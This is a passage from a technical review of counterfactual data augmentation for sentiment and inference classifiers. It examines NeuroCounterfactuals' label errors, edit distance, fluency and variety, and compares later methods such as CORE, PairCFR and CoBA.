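Accuracy on ordinary IMDb text is also a weak point. Howard and colleagues tested the classifiers on full-length reviews and on single sentences, of which 2,245 were originals and 2,381 came from the crowd revisions.

| Counterfactuals | Original sentences | Crowd-revised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.46 | 75.21 |
| Yang and colleagues | 79.68 | 77.63 |
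| Wang and Culotta | 80.25 | 77.62 |
| NeuroCFs-1g | 79.03 | 77.87 |
| NeuroCFs-np | 78.31 | 80.01 |
| Crowd workers | 77.58 | 84.27 |

NeuroCFs-np raised accuracy on revised sentences by 4.80 points but lowered it on original sentences by 2.15. Some loss is expected if the classifier stops using correlations that hold in IMDb but not elsewhere. Errors in the generated labels might also contribute, but they probably don't explain all of it, because the crowd workers' counterfactuals caused an even larger loss. The abstract reports improvements both in and out of domain, but on unedited movie reviews, accuracy improved only on SST-2, whose test sentences were in the steers' training data.

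### Many of the labels are wrong

The program gives each counterfactual the opposite label to its original, whether or not the rewrite succeeds. To find out how often it does, Howard and colleagues judged 50 counterfactuals from each automatic method themselves, without being told the method or the intended label. They call the share with the intended sentiment the steering accuracy:

- NeuroCFs-np: 46%
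- NeuroCFs-1g: 40%
- Wang and Culotta: 28%
- Yang and colleagues: 24%

This supports the argument that larger edits are more likely to flip the label, though most still don't. With 50 examples each, the gap between the two NeuroCFs variants is only three sentences. The judges could probably recognise some of the methods, since Wang and Culotta's program leaves out apostrophes.

The comparison may understate the advantage of larger edits. It used only originals for which every method had produced a counterfactual, so it excluded the many sentences with nothing the word editors could change. The judges also counted ungrammatical or nonsensical text as a failure, so the 54% failure rate for NeuroCFs-np may include outputs that express the right opinion but make no sense.

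Howard and colleagues acknowledge that these error rates rule out using the counterfactuals as a test set. If every failed rewrite kept its original sentiment, a perfect classifier would score only 46% on NeuroCFs-np. The paper nevertheless compares the difficulty of several counterfactual test sets. A RoBERTa-base classifier trained on Yelp reviews scored 80.46% on original IMDb sentences, 77.57% on the crowd revisions, 67.52% on the contrast sets, 67.63% on NeuroCFs-1g and 56.81% on NeuroCFs-np. The paper treats a larger drop as a sign of a harder test, but wrong labels would also produce a large drop.

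The reported drops don't match these scores either. The paper gives a drop of 25.39 points for NeuroCFs-np, but the two accuracies differ by 23.65. The other three drops are each 0.26 points too small. The starting figure of 80.46 may be a copying error, because the classifier trained without counterfactuals has the same score on the same sentences.

Wrong labels do less damage in training than in testing. If the sample is representative, about 2,600 of the 12,905 examples in the NeuroCFs-np training set are failed rewrites, so most of the data is sound. Even a failed rewrite can be partly useful. If a negative review of a horror film gets a counterfactual that is still negative but has a positive label, "horror" still appears under both labels. But words such as "boring" also appear under the positive label, which weakens the evidence the classifier should use.

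Some errors also do less harm than others. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes beer reviews labeled for smell, where a program might edit the sentence about taste by mistake. If it makes the taste bad, it strengthens a misleading link between taste and the smell label. Putting a complaint about the smell there instead would make the review nonsensical, but would be less harmful. A garbled NeuroCFs sentence full of praise would be similar to this second error.

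In *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), Le, Lal and Howard of Intel Labs later tested the effect of such errors on pairs of images and captions. They changed one noun in a caption, such as "remote" to "toy", and generated a matching pair of images. Annotators failed to match 26.82% of the images to the correct caption. The researchers then trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on two mixtures of real and generated pairs that were almost the same size. Its average retrieval score on a separate collection was 89.53 when the mixture included all the generated pairs, and 89.36 when it included only those the annotators had matched correctly.

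The result is encouraging, but the errors were less frequent than in NeuroCounterfactuals and often milder. In a sample of 100 mismatches, 15 arose because both captions fitted the image, as with "kids" and "girls", and another 15 seemed to be annotator mistakes. Many other images only left out a detail, which is a less direct contradiction than a negative review with a positive label.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion about text in *Truth or Twist?* (2025). They asked 90 people to label counterfactuals from five newer language models. On SST-2, people found that 42% to 73% had changed sentiment, depending on the model and prompting method, and automatic judges usually counted more changes than people did. Classifiers trained on counterfactuals did better when the labels came from judges that agreed more closely with people. The researchers attribute the worse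 results to wrong labels.

A newer system, *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), has a language model make a small edit, tests it on a classifier, and has the model try again with feedback if the prediction hasn't changed. This flipped the prediction for 96% to 100% of IMDb reviews, although a person might not agree with the new label. When the edited reviews were used for training, the results depended heavily on the type of feedback. One version raised accuracy from 77.93% to 93.07% on original reviews and from 50.09% to 90.07% on human revisions, close to the 92.73% and 91.26% from human counterfactuals. Another reached only 71.09% on the revisions. The *iFlip* classifier had far more room to improve than RoBERTa-base did in Howard and colleagues' experiment, because it started at chance level on the revisions, whereas RoBERTa-base started at 92.07%.

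## How close to the original should a counterfactual stay?

Small edits show a classifier which words decide the label in one sentence, but they can also teach it to ignore words that would decide the label in another. Nitish Joshi and He He argue this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, with an example from natural language inference. The first sentence describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence states that the two children are eating something, which follows from the first. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first. The word "two" appears in both versions, so a simple model trained only on them gives it no weight and misses the contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

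Small edits are useful, and also cause this problem, because the classifier stops relying on any word that editors leave alone, whether it is a spurious cue such as "horror" or a valid one such as "two". In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentiment classifier trained on swaps such as "good" for "terrible", which may misread a sarcastic question like "Is it a good movie ????".

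Joshi and He also prove a version of this for a toy linear model. Each example has valid features, whose relationship with the label always holds, and spurious ones, whose relationship with the label can change. If the edits cover too little of the valid evidence, training with counterfactuals gives a worse model than training without them. They judge a model by how far it is, in mean squared difference, from an ideal model that uses all the valid features and no spurious ones.

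Let *s* be the share of the valid evidence that the edits cover. Without counterfactuals, the error is 1/6. With them, the proof in the paper's appendix gives

1/2 + *s*/(1 + *s*) − *s*

which is larger than 1/6 when *s* is below about 0.767. However, the last term is wrong. The edited and unedited valid features both depend on the label, so they are correlated, but the proof sets that correlation to zero. Including it changes the last term from *s* to 2*s*/(1 + *s*), and the error becomes

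(1 − *s*) / (2(1 + *s*))

This is larger than 1/6 when *s* is below 1/2. Edits therefore need to cover half of the valid evidence, not three-quarters, to break even in this toy model. The conclusion that incomplete edits can do harm still holds.

To look for the effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted crowd workers' edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing words or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits that only inserted words. It scored 55.0% on negation edits, compared with 69.3% after training on 1,400 ordinary examples. The harm disappeared when insertions made up only a tenth of 7,000 training examples. RoBERTa then scored 77.3% on negation edits, the same as with ordinary data.

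When the researchers added more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose on MNLI, a collection of inference examples from many kinds of writing. But the crowd workers' edits as a whole weren't varied enough to help RoBERTa, which scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on them and 73.8% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. BERT scored about the same in both cases, with 60.2% after training on the edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary examples.

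The edits also strengthened a spurious correlation between negation and the label "contradiction". That label was already the most common among sentences containing words such as "no" and "not", and the edits increased its share. On MNLI examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with the edits and 63.3% after training without them.

All this supports making edits more varied, not necessarily larger. Joshi and He recommend diverse minimal edits, which a language model could produce by filling gaps in different parts of a sentence. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists closeness and diversity as separate goals. A loose counterfactual may change several cues at once, but large edits can still lack variety, as they would if a program ended every positive review with "in a long time".

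### Closeness, fluency and variety

Howard and colleagues computed the MoverScore of each set of counterfactuals and also measured its fluency with perplexity and its variety with Distinct-2. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total amount of text, so higher values mean less repetition.

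| Source | MoverScore | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.81 | 29.1 | 0.56 |
| Crowd workers | 0.70 | 19.3 | 0.49 |
| Wang and Culotta | 0.65 | 65.6 | 0.58 |
| NeuroCFs-np | 0.46 | 12.7 | 0.45 |
| NeuroCFs-1g | 0.20 | 14.1 | 0.38 |
| Steer without required words | 0.07 | 4.6 | 0.32 |

The paper describes its counterfactuals as more linguistically diverse than minimal edits, but both variants have lower Distinct-2 scores than every source of minimal edits. Sample size may explain some of this. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of pairs, so it tends to fall as a collection grows and common pairs such as "of the" repeat. This favours the two word editors, which produced the fewest counterfactuals. But the crowd workers' set, the largest at 8,506 sentences, still scores higher than NeuroCFs-np, which has 4,732.

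Distinct-2 is also a poor guide to useful variety. Wang and Culotta's program has the highest score, perhaps partly because bad word swaps create unusual word pairs, as in "how racism was best". Minimal edits also keep most of the original reviewers' wording. Distinct-2 doesn't measure whether the edits change different kinds of cue, which is what matters for Joshi and He's argument.

Fluency alone doesn't make counterfactuals good training data either. Text generated with steering but no required words had by far the lowest perplexity, yet classifiers trained on it did worse than those trained on NeuroCFs-np on every test except the original IMDb reviews.

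### Is there a best distance?

Howard and colleagues conclude from these results that the optimal degree of similarity lies somewhere between minimal edits and unconstrained generation. That is plausible, but they varied several other things along with similarity in their experiments.

The unconstrained text, for example, started from only the first token of the original, while NeuroCFs-np keeps a longer opening. Beam search is also deterministic, so without required words, every negative sentence beginning with "The" should get the same positive counterfactual. This repetition could account for some of the poor results, but the paper doesn't report how many different sentences the method produced.

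At the other end of the range, NeuroCFs-np did better than the two word-editing methods, but its labels were also right more often. The crowd workers' edits are a useful check because they stay about as close to the original as those of Wang and Culotta's program, with MoverScores of 0.70 and 0.65. Yet they beat the program's edits by more than five points on the contrast sets, and they beat NeuroCFs-np on four of the eight tests. Edits that stay close to the original can evidently produce either good or mediocre results.

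One experiment came closer to isolating the effect of similarity. Howard and colleagues generated several candidates for each original by varying a setting that affects output length. They built a "tight" set from the most similar candidates (average MoverScore 0.37) and a "loose" set from the least similar (0.11). The tight set did better by 0.94 points on the contrast sets, 0.78 on tweets and 0.49 on Amazon reviews. The loose set did better by 0.26 points on the original IMDb reviews, and the other four differences were 0.24 points or less.

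This is modest evidence for staying closer, but only among sentences that were already quite far from their originals. Even the tight set was looser than NeuroCFs-np, at 0.46, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy peaks near 0.46 or would keep rising with smaller edits.

Two further experiments suggest that the exact wording matters less than one might expect from the size of the edits. In the first, Howard and colleagues replaced each required concept with its nearest neighbour in ConceptNet. For example, "movies" became "citizen kane", and the resulting text praised a film that makes you feel "a little bit like citizen kane". These substitutions lowered the average MoverScore from 0.46 to 0.38 but changed accuracy by less than 0.4 points on every test. Training on both versions together raised accuracy on the contrast sets from 90.85% to 91.86% but lowered it on Yelp from 94.51%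 to 93.90%.

In the second experiment, Howard and colleagues added another version of many of the NeuroCFs-np sentences, choosing the one least similar to the first. This increased the number of counterfactuals from 4,732 to 7,489. Accuracy on the contrast sets kept rising as the number grew, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off. They suspect overfitting to IMDb, which makes sense because every version came from the same movie reviews.

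A better test of the claim that there is an optimal degree of similarity would use one generator, have people check the labels, and vary only the distance from the original, down to minimal edits.

### Later methods

No later study seems to compare NeuroCounterfactuals directly with a newer method, but several are relevant to the choice between small and large edits.

The best support for a middle distance from the original comes from *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022). Its system searches about 8 million sentences from Amazon movie reviews, Yelp and IMDb for ones that express the opposite opinion. It then prompts GPT-3, a large language model, to make a small edit to the original review using words from the results. The retrieved words are meant to help GPT-3 go beyond the obvious antonyms. For one negative review, they led it to write "spectacular" and "production".

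The researchers added 1,700 of these edited reviews to the full IMDb training set and trained DeBERTa, another pretrained network, on the combined data. For comparison, they added crowd workers' revisions or the retrieved text itself instead. In the table, the edit distance is 0 for identical texts, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Added data | Edit distance | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Contrast sets |
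|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.30 | 84.63 | 90.04 | 81.35 |
| Crowd revisions | 0.156 | 75.77 | 88.19 | 91.31 | 86.68 |
| CORE | 0.506 | 78.12 | 90.82 | 92.01 | 84.63 |
| Retrieved text | 0.830 | 74.09 | 88.30 | 91.19 | 79.30 |

CORE did best of these on tweets, SST-2 and Yelp, while the smaller human edits did best on the contrast sets. More accurate labels can't explain CORE's lead over the human edits, because 41% of the CORE labels in a sample of 100 were wrong. But its search collection included Yelp reviews, so it may have learned some of that site's vocabulary. GPT-3 without retrieved words did slightly better on Yelp, at 92.31%, but trailed CORE by more than two points on tweets and SST-2.

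Dixit and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity, but their main diversity score compares each edited review with its own original, so it is another measure of distance. A count of edit types in inference data is better evidence. GPT-3 without retrieved words used negation 1,400 times, compared with 691 times for CORE.

*PairCFR* takes a different approach, keeping the crowd workers' small edits and changing how the classifier learns from them. With the usual training loss, a classifier can tell an original from its counterfactual by looking only at the edited words. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss, which rewards the classifier for representing examples with the same label similarly and examples with different labels differently:

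*C* = −log [ e^(*s*⁺/τ) / (e^(*s*⁺/τ) + Σₙ e^(*s*ₙ/τ)) ]

Here *s*⁺ is the similarity between an example and another with the same label, and each *s*ₙ is its similarity to an example with a different label. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss separates them. The examples with different labels include the counterfactual but also unrelated reviews, which differ by much more than a few edited words, so the classifier can also lower the loss by using the rest of the text. The full loss is λ*C* + (1 − λ)*E*, where *E* is the usual loss and λ sets the weight of each term.

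With the same edits, this raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on Amazon, Yelp, tweets and SST-2 from 87.65% to 89.87%. Most of that gain may come from the contrastive loss, since another contrastive method reached 89.50% without counterfactuals. Still, the result suggests that the training method causes some of the harm seen with small edits.

Qiu and colleagues also tested variety by increasing the number of edits per original from one to four on inference data. Average accuracy outside the training source rose from 58.62% to 64.51%, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so a comparison with 20,000 ordinary examples, which gave 61.22%, is more informative. Much of that 3.29-point difference came from a single test of reliance on overlapping words, where accuracy was 67.11% with the four-edit set and 52.89% with the ordinary examples.

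Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) explicitly drop minimal change as a goal in *COBA*. A language model breaks a review into short statements, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh". Several classifiers then vote on which words decide the label. The language model changes the statements containing those words and keeps the ones containing words that only some classifiers rely on. It then shuffles some of the remaining statements, deletes a few, and writes a new review from the result.

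On human-edited IMDb reviews, BERT scored 87.2% when trained with CoBA and 86.1% with AutoCAD, an automatic method that makes minimal edits. On human-edited inference examples, it scored 75.8% with CoBA and 75.6% with AutoCAD. These are small gains for giving up minimal edits. Without counterfactuals in its training data, BERT scored 52.3% on the IMDb test, which is surprisingly low given that Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 82.2% on crowd-revised reviews.

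When a classifier trained on IMDb was tested on SST-2, CoBA scored 83.2 on AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples, and AutoCAD scored 80.1. But AugGPT, which uses a language model to add variety without targeting spurious correlations, scored 83.0. For that test, varied text may have mattered more than flipping the label. Similarly, in medical imaging, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) found that counterfactual images were less diverse than newly generated ones when few labelled images were available, and that the new images worked better for training.

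Better language models have made fluent counterfactuals easy to write, but those tested in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* struggled to keep the changes minimal. Small edits are still useful for neutralising a particular cue, as Román Jaimes (2025) shows for natural language inference data in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*.

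In that data, every pair whose second sentence contained "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". Román Jaimes kept those second sentences and had GPT-5-mini minimally edit the first sentence of each pair to change the label. Two language models then had to approve each result. In the resulting validation set, only half of the pairs with "nobody is" were labeled "contradiction".

Training a small network on these pairs, mixed with a fresh sample of ordinary data in each pass, raised its consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%, whereas training on the pairs alone lowered it to 84.1%. The consistency test used 468 pairs generated the same way as the training pairs, so part of the gain may come from the network learning GPT-5-mini's editing style. The study didn't test the network on inference examples from other sources, where Joshi and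 He had found small edits least helpful.
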